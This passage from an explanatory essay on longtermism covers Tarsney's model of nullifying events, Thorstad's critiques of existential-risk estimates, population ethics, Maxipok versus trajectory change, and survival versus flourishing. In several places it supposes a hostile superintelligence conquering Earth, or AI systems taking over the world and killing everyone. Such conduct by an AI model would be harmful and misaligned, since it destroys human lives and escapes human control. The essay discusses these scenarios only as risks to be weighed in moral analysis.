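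He chooses figures unfavourable to longtermism. He assumes that if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years, humanity's chance of surviving that period would rise by one percentage point. The $1 million buys about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of the total, so it would raise the chance of survival by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

Later events can cancel the benefit. A second catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the research saved. Alternatively, if humanity had died out, another species or an alien civilisation might have filled the gap. After either event, it no longer matters whether humanity survived the first thousand years. If such nullifying events occur at a constant yearly rate r, the chance that none has happened by year t is e^(−rt). Adding this up over all future years gives an average of 1/r years before the effect ends, provided 1/r is short compared with the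 time Earth stays habitable. If humanity stays on Earth, then:

expected benefit ≈ change in probability of survival × value per year ÷ r

Tarsney assumes that civilisation produces 6 billion QALYs a year. With one nullifying event per million years on average, r is 10⁻⁶ and the benefit is:

2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 × 10⁹ ÷ 10⁻⁶ = 120 QALYs

Public health does more than 80 times as much good as the alternative. If nothing cancelled the alternative's effect, it would last the 500 million years Tarsney allows for life on Earth and be worth 60,000 QALYs, six times as much as public health. The two options do equal good if nullifying events occur about once every 83 million years.

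Tarsney finds this threshold extremely demanding, and suggests that the evolution of another intelligent species might by itself exceed it. But MacAskill's estimate of that chance is somewhat better than even over hundreds of millions of years, or a few in a billion per year. That is well below the threshold of 12 in a billion, and later catastrophes are a larger worry.

Tarsney also models a humanity that settles space, which changes the result greatly. In this model, humanity spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, with an average of 300 million people around each star. The number of stars within reach grows roughly with the cube of time, at least within the Milky Way. An effect that lasts ten times as long therefore covers about a thousand times as many stars for ten times as many years, so its value rises about 10,000-fold. The table shows the value of the research as a multiple of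 the value of public health.

| Nullifying events per year | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles space |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 450 billion |

With space settlement, the research is more valuable than public health if nullifying events come less often than about once every 7,400 years. Even a small chance of this can be enough. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that humanity settles space and, if it does, one in a thousand that nullifying events come at most once every million years on average (r ≤ 10⁻⁶). This one-in-a-million combination alone gives the research 47 times the expected value of public health. Tarsney considers such probabilities cautious but admits that they are partly subjective. One reviewer of his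 paper would have given some of his more extreme assumptions, about very fast space travel and huge populations of digital minds, a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

Assuming that present spending is more effective is a less exotic way to rescue the conclusion. Greaves and MacAskill's AI figures imply that $1 million lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10⁻⁸, half a million times Tarsney's figure. In Tarsney's Earth-only model, ignoring other dangers in the first thousand years, that reduction yields 60 QALYs for every year the effect lasts. The effect then needs to last only about 170 years to match public health. On those assumptions, the effectiveness of present spending matters far more than whether civilisation is stable for millions of years.

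Tarsney suspects that later events are more likely to cancel the effects of changing values and institutions than the effects of preventing extinction. Later generations can undo a reform, or introduce it themselves if we fail to. AI-enabled lock-in would reduce this difference by making some political outcomes nearly as hard to reverse as extinction.

### How far ahead people can predict

The available evidence on forecasting is discouraging. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on political experts, accuracy fell towards chance within about five years, though Tarsney notes that it stayed significantly above chance. A 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, which Tarsney also cites, found evidence that long-term forecasts did worse than random guesses. Small differences in the present state of a complex system can grow into large ones, which may help explain why accuracy declines.

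These studies provide little direct evidence about predictions over millennia. In a 2019 survey, Luke Muehlhauser counted any forecast of ten years or more as long-term, and many of those he covered were vague or gave no probabilities. Tarsney knows of no comparable data on forecasts more than a century ahead. Successful long-range predictions are also hard to find in history, although the founders of some family fortunes may have predicted correctly that their distant heirs would benefit.

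The difficulty of predicting the distant future weakens the case for some projects more than others, because they require different predictions. The case for asteroid defence depends on the chance of an impact over the coming decades and on the safe assumption that extinction is permanent. Someone designing a constitution for AI systems to enforce would have to foresee which rules will survive, how later societies will apply them, and whether people would otherwise have adopted something better.

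## How continuing risk lowers the value of safety work

Preventing a catastrophe this century protects the distant future only if humanity also survives the centuries that follow. The philosopher David Thorstad bases a critique of longtermism on this point. He accepts the total view and expected value for the sake of argument, but disputes the calculations. His *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023; revised version in *Ethics*, 2024) argues that longtermists overestimate the value of safety work, often by orders of magnitude, because they overlook later risks and population decline.

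### Risk per century and cumulative risk

Period risk, r_P, is the chance of an existential catastrophe in a single century. Cumulative risk, r_C, is the chance of at least one over N centuries:

r_C = 1 − (1 − r_P)^N

At 1% per century, the cumulative risk is 63% over 100 centuries. The chance of surviving 10,000 centuries is about 2 in 10⁴⁴.

Thorstad applies the distinction to a 2013 calculation by Bostrom, who supposed that a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years, or 10¹⁶ lives. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then be worth 10⁸ lives. This is correct only if the reduction applies to the cumulative risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must average about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. (The working paper prints 1.6 × 10⁻⁶.) Many longtermists put this century's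 risk at 15% to 20%, roughly 100,000 times higher.

If later centuries are already very safe, a small cut in this century's risk lowers the cumulative risk by almost as much, and Bostrom's figure is about right. But if later centuries are dangerous, lowering the cumulative risk that much would also require people not yet born to reduce the risk in their own time. Thorstad calculates that after one century with a 10% risk, it would take 100,000 centuries with no risk to bring the average down to one in a million per century. We have little power to make later generations keep risk that low.

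### Background risk

Removing one danger leaves humanity exposed to the others. Thorstad illustrates this with a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered a $250 billion programme that cuts the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that Earth would otherwise support ten billion people for a million years, or 10¹⁶ life-years. If the biological risk b is 1 in 10,000 per century, the programme saves 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 × 10¹⁶ = 10¹⁰ life-years, at $25 each.

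Thorstad replaces the guaranteed million years with a constant total risk r in every century. Ten billion people live 10¹² years per century, so the expected number of future life-years is about 10¹² × (1 − r)/r. The programme lowers the total risk from r to r − 0.01b, which adds:

10¹² × 0.01b ÷ (r(r − 0.01b)) life-years

With b = 0.0001 and r = 0.2, the formula gives a gain of about 25 million life-years, at $10,000 each. That is a 400-fold rise in cost, even on the generous assumption that the programme reduces biological risk in every future century. If it does so only in this century, the gain is 10¹² × 0.01b ÷ r, or 5 million life-years, at $50,000 each. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health work is about $100 per life-year. Even if total risk were only 1%, reducing biological risk in this century alone would cost $2,500 per life-year, about 25 times that benchmark.

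The same correction lowers the value of AI safety spending in Greaves and MacAskill's Earth-only estimate. If humanity faces a 20% risk in every century, surviving this one secures only about 50 billion expected lives rather than 10¹⁴, so $100 saves 0.05 lives instead of 100 lives, only twice the bednet figure. At a constant risk of 1% per century, $100 saves 1 life, and at 0.1% it saves 10.

### Population dynamics

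The third correction concerns how many people will be born. Estimates like Newberry's are based on how many people a planet or galaxy could support, whereas demographers ask how many children people are likely to have. The world's fertility rate has fallen from over five children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3, and many countries are well below the two or so needed to keep a population steady. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman. Only 20 to 30 billion more people would then ever live, even if nothing wiped humanity out. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, AI safety would do only about as much good as bednets with so few future lives.

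Groups with high birth rates might eventually make up most of the population and reverse its decline. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling in those groups too, and that many children do not keep their parents' family norms. He also does not expect technology to solve the problem by making parenthood easier, since washing machines, disposable nappies and shorter working hours have not done so. These are good reasons to expect decline over the next few centuries, but much weaker reasons to expect it over the next million years, when a small change in birth rates would be enough to turn decline into growth.

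Thorstad also slows the expansion in Tarsney's model of space settlement. He supposes that settlers spend a thousand years filling each new planet before moving to the next star, about five light-years away, which makes expansion 20 times slower. For the research to beat public health, nullifying events must then occur less often than about once every 69,000 years, compared with once every 7,400 years in the original model.

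Digital minds could change this, because their designers could make them want to multiply. Thorstad notes, without drawing a conclusion from this, that anyone who values large digital populations might then have reason to protect them even at the expense of future humans.

### Why pessimism weakens the case

*High risk, low reward* (2023), also by Thorstad, derives a more general result from a model he takes from Ord. Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth v, and that the risk of extinction is r in every century. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is:

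v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20%, the whole future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for all later ones, which adds up to v/r. The value of the cut is therefore:

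f × r × v/r = f × v

Halving this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. Halving a 20% risk adds 10 percentage points to our chance of survival, but the future we gain is worth 5v, so the benefit is 0.5v. Halving a 2% risk adds one percentage point and the future is worth 50v, so the benefit is again 0.5v. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth no more than v, the value of one century.

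In this model, a higher level of risk does not change the value of cutting the risk by a given proportion, and it lowers the value of cutting it by a fixed amount. Removing 0.1 percentage points of risk is worth 0.5v when the risk is 0.2%, but only 0.005v when it is 20%. This conflicts with the usual assumption that greater danger makes prevention more important. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median of 19% for extinction. If later centuries are equally dangerous, estimates this high undermine the claim that safety work has astronomical value, while lower estimates make it easier to defend.

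Continuing risk has the same effect as a discount rate. A risk of 20% per century reduces the expected value of future lives by about 0.22% a year, without implying that those lives matter less.

A benefit of f × v can still be very large by ordinary standards. If a century contains ten billion lives, cutting this century's risk by a thousandth of its level is worth ten million lives. At $4,000 per life, that would justify spending $40 billion. The result therefore weakens the case for strong longtermism much more than the case for safety work. Thorstad partly acknowledges this when he says that such work may still be quite valuable.

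### When later centuries are worth more

The model assumes that every century has the same value, v. Thorstad also lets value grow, so that the Nth century is worth N, N² or N³ times v. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

| Growth in value | 20% risk | 2% risk | 0.2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear (N) | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic (N²) | 4.5v | 495v | 50,000v |
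| Cubic (N³) | 60v | 74,000v | 75 million v |

Growth makes safety work more valuable, but it also makes that value fall more steeply as the assumed continuing risk rises. With quadratic growth, the same proportional cut in risk is worth about 11,000 times as much when the risk is 0.2% as when it is 20%.

A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad's 2022 forum post on the argument, thought a sudden jump in value was more realistic than steady growth. A civilisation that used even a modest share of the Sun's energy might produce a billion times as much value per century as ours does. If the risk is 20% in every century and the jump comes after ten centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about ten million v, where v is the value of our century. If the jump comes after 100 centuries, it adds only 0.02v to the value of that cut, because humanity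 would almost certainly be extinct by then. So high permanent risk is not enough to refute the longtermist case, which also depends on how soon large populations arrive.

### The time of perils

Longtermists can also deny that the risk will stay high. According to the time of perils hypothesis, we live in an unusually dangerous period, after which existential risk will fall to a permanently low level. Thorstad traces the idea to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that civilisations on many worlds discover how to destroy themselves and only some learn restraint in time.

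Suppose the danger lasts N centuries, counting this one, with a risk of r in each. Afterwards the risk falls to r_L, and the safe future is worth V_safe = v(1 − r_L)/r_L. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth:

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × V_safe

The first part cannot exceed v. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of safety, and it can be very large. The table uses a 20% risk during the perilous period and a one-tenth cut in risk this century.

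| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 27v | 3v | 0.1v |

Safety work therefore keeps most of its original value only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is tiny. If two perilous centuries are followed by a risk of 0.01%, the estimated value in Greaves and MacAskill's AI case recovers from 0.05 lives per $100 to about 80. With ten perilous centuries, it recovers to about 13.

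The risk does not need to fall suddenly. If it is 20% in the first century and halves every century after that, humanity has about a 65% chance of never going extinct.

### Would growing wisdom end the danger?

Sagan and Ord both blame the danger on technology that has outpaced our wisdom. Ord compares humanity to a young person who may grow more patient, prudent and united. Thorstad finds this comparison too vague to support a fall in risk of several orders of magnitude. He argues that a country with 5% of the world's people bears about 5% of the harm from a global catastrophe, so uniting under a world government would give that government at most 20 times as much reason to prevent one. Patience is also limited, because voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

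The argument about unity is weaker than it looks because it limits only how much more a united world would care about safety, not how much safer that world would be. Unity might end arms races, for example, which would remove some dangers that no country can remove alone. Still, neither Sagan nor Ord explains why such a change should come within a few centuries, or why it should last. Another version of the argument is economic, and holds that richer societies choose to buy more safety.

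### Would space settlement make humanity safe?

Thorstad accepts that settling other planets would protect us from disasters confined to one planet, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, but these make up very little of the risk that worries longtermists. Ord puts all natural risks at about 1 in 10,000 for the coming century and total existential risk at 1 in 6. A colony on Mars would probably not stop a hostile superintelligence that had conquered the Earth. Settlements light-years apart would be safer, but we probably won't have them for millennia, and at a risk of 20% per century, humanity has only about a 1% chance of surviving the next two thousand years.

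Matthew Rendall's *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024) replies that not every settlement has to survive. Some groups would leave Earth to escape its dangers, and might cut off all communication so that no hostile AI or destructive ideology could reach them. A few such refuges could be enough for a long future. Commenters on the post were doubtful. Present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years, so an AI capable of killing everyone on Earth could probably reach the colonies too, and they would be more fragile. One commenter thought more colonies would mean more chances for someone to build a weapon that threatened them all. Rendall also acknowledges that expansion might create worse risks than it removes.

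### Would AI lower the other risks?

Thorstad's paper explicitly sets aside the argument that many longtermists find most convincing. A superintelligence that didn't destroy us might help us control every other danger, or even govern the world and prevent catastrophes itself. In that case, the decisive period could be short and the risk afterwards extremely low.

Rendall's *Extinction risk and longtermism* (2024) adds that we should not treat AI as equally dangerous in every century. Nuclear war can happen in any year that nuclear weapons exist, but the arrival of superintelligence may be a single transition, with much of the risk behind us if we survive it. Superintelligence may also be impossible, in which case that danger never existed. Rendall puts the chance that something will secure our long-term survival at 5% to 10%, and admits that this is subjective. If there were a 5% chance of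 the two-century scenario above, AI safety would save about 4 lives per $100, or 160 times as many as bednets.

Thorstad objects that assigning a probability to a future level of risk gives no reason to believe that risk will reach that level. Safety through AI also requires the system to stay both benevolent and in control. If it preserved a cruel regime instead, humanity's long survival might not be good.

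### Uncertainty about future risk

Even without a detailed story about AI, it would be overconfident to assume that the risk will stay at 20% forever. Commenters on Thorstad's forum post debated whether a return to safety would be more surprising than permanent danger. One argued that the risk must have been low for most of history, since we are still here, so a temporary rise is at least as natural as a permanent one. Another replied that risk might also rise and fall repeatedly or drift at random. The first commenter conceded that this was a serious omission, but still thought that a general suspicion of a return to safety could not justify odds of 100,000 to 1 against it.

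Uncertainty about the yearly risk of extinction favours longtermism because the lowest possible rates contribute most to the expected length of the future. Rendall discusses a report on climate change by the economist Nicholas Stern, which assumed a 0.1% risk of extinction each year. At that rate, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is less than 1 in 22,000. Another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thought Stern's figure was at least ten times too high. At 0.01% a year, the chance is 37%. Someone who found the two rates equally credible should therefore estimate the chance of survival at about 18%, which is half the optimistic figure but about 4,000 times the pessimistic one.

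Bentham's Bulldog (2025) makes a similar point in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. If there is only a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and a 10% chance that nothing else kills us first, the value of preventing a catastrophe today falls by a factor of 100. On the Earth-only estimate for AI, that leaves 1 life per $100, which is still 40 times the bednet figure.

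Thorstad stresses that the corrections can combine, and safety alone does not remove the correction for population. For longtermists to keep a large advantage, the danger must pass and the population, human or digital, must not dwindle.

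## Whether to lengthen the future or improve it

The largest numbers in longtermist calculations come from counting it as a loss when a happy life never begins. Population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes containing different people, offers several alternatives to that assumption. Greaves explains in *Population axiology* that every leading theory faces serious objections. Impossibility theorems prove that no theory can satisfy all the principles most of us find compelling, so choosing a theory means choosing which intuition to give up. That choice also affects whether longtermists should aim for a longer future or a better one.

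### Total, critical-level and average views

The best argument for the total view appeals to symmetry. Nearly everyone agrees that creating a person who will live in constant agony makes the world worse. If a bad life can count against creating someone, it is hard to see why a good life can't count in favour. If it does, extinction would mean losing the wellbeing of everyone who would otherwise have lived.

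The main drawback of the total view is that it leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Suppose one world has 10 billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each, and another has 10 trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 each. The totals are 1 trillion and 10 trillion, so the second world is better on the total view. Most people find this very hard to accept, but *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* (Budolfson and Spears, 2022) reports formal proofs that any theory that avoids it must have some other drawback.

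Critical-level views subtract a threshold, say 5, from the wellbeing of each life. Each life in the crowded world then counts as −4, so the smaller world ranks higher. The drawback is that adding 100 people with mildly happy lives, at 3 each, makes the world worse by 200 units, while adding one person in torment, at −100, makes it worse by only 105. Extinction is still an enormous loss on such a view if future lives would usually be above the threshold.

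Another option is to judge a world by the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. On this view, extinction is bad only if later people would have raised the average. A drawback is that whether a couple should have a child then depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

### Person-affecting and neutral views

The best argument for a person-affecting view is that a loss needs a victim, and people who never exist cannot be victims. The main objection is the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous. Suppose a government decides to use up a country's natural resources. The policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive. After a few centuries, everyone alive is someone who would not have existed if the government had conserved the resources. These people are poorer than the others would have been, but their lives are still worth living. The policy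 was therefore not worse for any of them, and a strict person-affecting view implies that it did them no harm, even though most of us think it was wrong.

Some people hold instead that adding a happy person is neutral. If "neutral" means that the world is equally good with or without that person, the view contradicts itself. Adding a child with a wellbeing of 50 would leave the world as good as before, and so would adding the same child with a wellbeing of 80. The two worlds with the child would then be equally good, although the second is better for the child. Defenders can say that worlds with and without the child cannot be ranked, but then their view gives less guidance on how much to spend on preventing extinction.

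Many people who think that adding happy lives doesn't make the world better still think that adding miserable lives makes it worse. Philosophers call this combination the procreation asymmetry. It has the awkward implication that painless extinction would be better than a future in which 100 trillion people live and 99.9% of them are happy, because the 100 billion miserable people count against that future and nothing counts in its favour. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* considers the asymmetry alongside negative utilitarianism, which can lead to the same conclusion more directly.

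### Suffering-focused views

Negative utilitarians hold that only suffering matters. Their best argument is that extreme suffering has an urgency that happiness lacks. Few of us would let someone be tortured so that a crowd of contented people could become ecstatic. The main problem with the view is that it implies it would be right to end a wonderful world painlessly to spare one person a headache.

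Milder versions count happiness too but give suffering more weight, and whether survival is good depends on how much more. If the future holds seven units of happiness for every unit of suffering, it is good when suffering counts four times as much as happiness and bad when it counts ten times as much. In the essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) estimates the right weight at roughly 4 to 10, after allowing for moral uncertainty.

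Greaves (2023) notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that some people think early human extinction would be good even on the total view, because of what humans do to other animals. That argument also depends on what would happen without us. Wild animals would go on suffering, and any civilisation that replaced ours might treat animals no better than we do.

Someone unsure which theory is right could weight the value each theory assigns to an option by the probability that the theory is true. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, show that as the number of lives at stake grows, this method increasingly favours whatever is best on the total and critical-level views, even for someone who thinks those views are probably false. If you give the total view a 1% chance of being right, averting an extinction that would prevent 10¹⁴ future lives still has an expected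 value of a trillion lives, far more than saving a million people today. But the method requires a common scale for comparing value across theories, and there is no agreed way to construct one. A small credence in a suffering-focused view could also dominate the calculation and favour the opposite choice.

### Futures with many people either way

Greaves and MacAskill have a better reply to people who reject the total view, which is that a large number of beings may exist whatever we do, and our choices could affect how well they live. An AI system that took over the world might settle other star systems, because more resources help with almost any goal, from doing research to building temples. It might create a vast workforce to do this. A dictator who handed power to an AI might also want a large population of followers.

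| View | Is extinction a vast loss of future value? | Does it matter how well a large future population lives? |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Yes, if lives are good on balance | Yes |
| Critical-level | Yes, if lives are above the threshold | Yes |
| Average | Only if later lives would raise the average | Yes |
| Wide person-affecting | No | Yes |
| Narrow person-affecting | No | Not if the people would be different |
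| Suffering-focused | No, and it may be a gain | Yes, especially if suffering falls |

The two person-affecting views differ over the non-identity problem. Suppose one future has 10 billion people with a wellbeing of 80, and another has 10 billion different people with a wellbeing of 20. On a narrow view, we cannot compare the two futures, because nobody exists in both. On a wide view, we can compare them by pairing each person in one with a person in the other, which gives a difference of 60 for every pair. Greaves and MacAskill reject narrow views as implausible because they make such futures incomparable. Someone who accepts a narrow view will not be persuaded by Thornley's claim that steering superintelligence is important "on all plausible moral views".

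The non-identity problem also affects the deontic thesis. Even if one populated future is much better than another, the people in the worse one would owe their existence to our choice. This makes it harder to say that we wronged them, or that we were obliged to choose differently. *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'* (Southan 2022) covers a paper on this subject.

The reply also depends on who or what would populate the future. If the AI systems that replaced us were not conscious and created nobody who was, their civilisation would contain no wellbeing. For someone with a wide person-affecting view, the takeover would then be no worse than extinction. A permanent dictatorship over billions of people is therefore a safer example than an AI takeover. Such a dictatorship is also one of the few risks that matter even if humanity's survival is bad on balance, because it can make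 a bad future worse.

Other disasters fall in between. Greaves describes a nuclear war whose few survivors never rebuild an advanced civilisation, and extreme climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support. On the total view, both could be nearly as bad as extinction. On a wide person-affecting view, it doesn't matter that fewer people exist, but the poverty of those who do exist matters a great deal.

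### Maxipok and the world government

Even someone who accepts the total view has to decide whether to concentrate on preventing catastrophe. Bostrom proposed that people pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe, a rule he called Maxipok. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) argues that this is the wrong priority even for strong longtermists, because some actions can greatly improve the future without preventing a catastrophe.

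They compare an action x with a baseline b, in which we waste the time or money. P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. If a catastrophe leaves a future worth nothing, the action's value is:

(P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b)

The first part is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if no catastrophe occurs.

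In their main example, small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. But it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, making civilisation 5% worse at all future times. If the future is worth 1 without the government, the sum is:

(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

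The world government would reduce the future's value by a net 4%, yet it is the right choice under Maxipok. The length of the future does not change this result, since it multiplies both the benefit of lower risk and the loss of value. The government would be worth having only if it reduced risk by more than 5 percentage points.

The result depends on the danger lasting only one century. Suppose bioweapons pose a 1% risk in every century and other dangers add another 1%. Humanity can then expect about 49 more centuries without the government and about 99 with it. Each of those 99 is worth 5% less, so together they are worth about 94 centuries at full value, and the government would nearly double the value of the future.

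### Dichotomy

Maxipok would be a good guide if nearly all futures were either close to the best possible or close to worthless, and nothing we did could produce one in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. If it is true, all surviving futures have about the same value, so K_x barely differs from K_b and the trajectory impact almost disappears. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. MacAskill and Assadi consider three reasons to believe Dichotomy and reject them all.

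Decent societies may converge on the best way to live, so any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of what is possible might eventually achieve 90%. But an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

A more sophisticated version relies on wealth. Suppose someone's satisfaction is ln x + 0.001y, where x is what she spends on herself and y is what she spends on moral causes. Once she has spent 1,000 units on herself, she gains more satisfaction from spending every further unit on moral causes. If she has a billion units, 99.9999% goes to those causes. But her causes might be misguided, such as building endless temples to her favourite god. Some selfish desires are also hard to satisfy. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all.

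Alternatively, there may be a limit to how good the future can be. If 100 billion people were living in freedom, peace and great happiness on a restored Earth, hardly anyone would accept a 99.9% risk of painless extinction for a 0.1% chance of something even better. If this world is close to the limit, perhaps most surviving civilisations would reach that limit. However, it has to be low enough for most of them to reach, yet high enough that we aren't already close to it.

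Suffering is a bigger problem for this defence, because there seems to be no limit to how bad things can get. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future in which a huge number of beings suffer excruciating pain. We could gamble on a technology that would either end civilisation painlessly before this happened or create ten times as many victims. If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, we should gamble only when the chance of a painless end is above 90%. The article gives this condition the wrong way round. About 10²² star systems are within reach, so if goodness has a low limit and badness does not, even a tiny chance of the worst future could make humanity's survival bad in expectation.

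The last defence is that the best uses of resources may be vastly better than almost all others. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever produces the most value per unit of resources "valorium". A future without it might be worth less than a thousandth as much as one with it. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next, which suggests that some experiences are far better than others. But most people would probably prefer ten years as good as the best moments of their lives to three days of the best possible experience followed by ten neutral years. This preference implies that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as those moments. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, since human preferences may be a poor guide to what other minds could feel.

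They also object more generally that different groups may control different parts of space, and only some may use their share well. If 30% of resources go to valorium and the rest produce almost nothing, the future achieves about 30% of its potential. Small changes in who controls which resources would then change the future's value slightly but permanently. This argument is strongest if there are only a few groups. With millions of independent groups, the good and bad ones might average out, leaving most surviving futures about equally valuable and hard to influence.

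Uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy. If you think it might be true but also take seriously several views on which the value of futures varies continuously, your overall estimate will include many futures of middling value, unless the stakes are much higher if Dichotomy is true. Whether they are again depends on how we compare value across moral theories.

Someone could defend a focus on survival without Dichotomy by arguing that only extinction has permanent effects, but this argument supports a narrower principle than Maxipok. It would no longer make preventing an AI takeover a priority, because a civilisation of human origin would still exist if AI systems killed everyone and built their own. MacAskill and Assadi also think that some values, institutions or distributions of power are at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct.

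### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb, which can be useful even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer. Cotton-Barratt makes this point in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies* and objects that MacAskill and Assadi attack a much stronger principle. On their version, in the decisions that matter most for the far future, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best at reducing existential risk. One counterexample would refute that principle, but to replace a rule of thumb, they would have to show that people who followed some other rule would usually do better.

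Cotton-Barratt also finds a weaker form of Dichotomy more plausible. Perhaps most of the ways the future could become locked into something worse would leave it with less than 10% of its potential value. These outcomes would then count as existential catastrophes, and anyone following Maxipok would already aim to prevent them. A permanent division of space between good and bad civilisations would be an exception.

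MacAskill and Assadi instead recommend working on "grand challenges", events in which our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Their suggestions include temporarily banning claims to resources in space, setting expiry dates for major treaties, and ensuring that no single country or company controls advanced AI. Rival governments might find it much easier to agree on preventing human extinction than on which values should shape the future. Effective Altruism Forum user jackva doubts that the debate has much practical use, because few projects predictably lengthen the future without also improving it, or improve it without also lengthening it.

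### Survival and flourishing

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill makes the case for improving the future with a simpler formula:

expected value of the future ≈ S × F

S is the probability of surviving this century without an existential catastrophe. F, for flourishing, is the expected value of the future if we survive, as a share of the best future we could feasibly achieve. MacAskill suggests that S is about 80% and F about 10%, so the future is worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Making survival certain would raise this to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Making the future as good as possible, with no change in the odds of survival, would raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would be as good as making survival certain.

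| Survival (S) | Flourishing (F) | Gain from perfect survival | Gain from perfect flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| 65% | 50% | 0.175 | 0.325 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.18 | 0.08 |

Whichever of the two is further from 100% offers the larger gain, so the argument depends on F being low. MacAskill sets a very demanding benchmark, the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so a future far better than the present could still score 1%. He and Fin Moorhouse argue that a near-best future is a small target, because a society could get most things right and still make one disastrous mistake, such as mistreating digital minds. If value is the product of five factors, for example, a society that scores 60% on each achieves about 8% of the possible value.

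In a supplement to the essays, MacAskill and Philip Trammell add that worlds in need of saving may be worse than average. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and, if it survives, a future worth 19% of the best feasible one. The badly run world has a 38% risk and a future worth only 1%. If we prevent a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that we live in the badly run world. The future we saved is then worth 1.9% of the best feasible one on average, rather than the 10% we get by weighting the two worlds equally, so preventing catastrophe does about a fifth as much good as it first appeared.

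None of this shows that we can do much to improve F, and MacAskill considers this doubt the strongest argument against his position. A foundation can stockpile protective equipment against pandemics on its own, but rules for space settlement or the rights of digital minds require governments to cooperate. People may also oppose changes that go against their interests. And superintelligence might arrive before a new field of research has time to develop. He replies that work on AI risk once looked equally hopeless, but became more practical as researchers developed the field.

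MacAskill and Trammell guess that the problem of flourishing is about 100 times larger than the problem of survival, 10 to 100 times more neglected, and 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on. They say that the differences in neglectedness and difficulty roughly cancel out. Taken literally, this makes work on flourishing about 100 times more valuable, but they conclude only that work on the two problems is roughly comparable in value. Their caution seems sensible, because the difficulty of improving flourishing may be part of why few people work on it.

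The model also cannot represent a future with more suffering than happiness, because a product of factors between 0 and 1 is never negative. MacAskill and Trammell explicitly assume that F is positive on average. If F were −10%, raising the probability of survival from 80% to 100% would lower the expected value of the future by 0.02, but raising F would still help. MacAskill thinks that increasing the good in the future is generally a higher priority than preventing astronomical suffering, but says he is far from certain.

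## Whether to develop technology faster or more safely

If a large and happy future would be good, reaching it later loses some of that good. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, so every year before humanity settles space wastes energy that could have supported people. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated this loss and concluded that the total view favours safety over speed, although it seems at first to favour the fastest possible technological progress.

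### Astronomical waste

Bostrom's estimate covers the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way:

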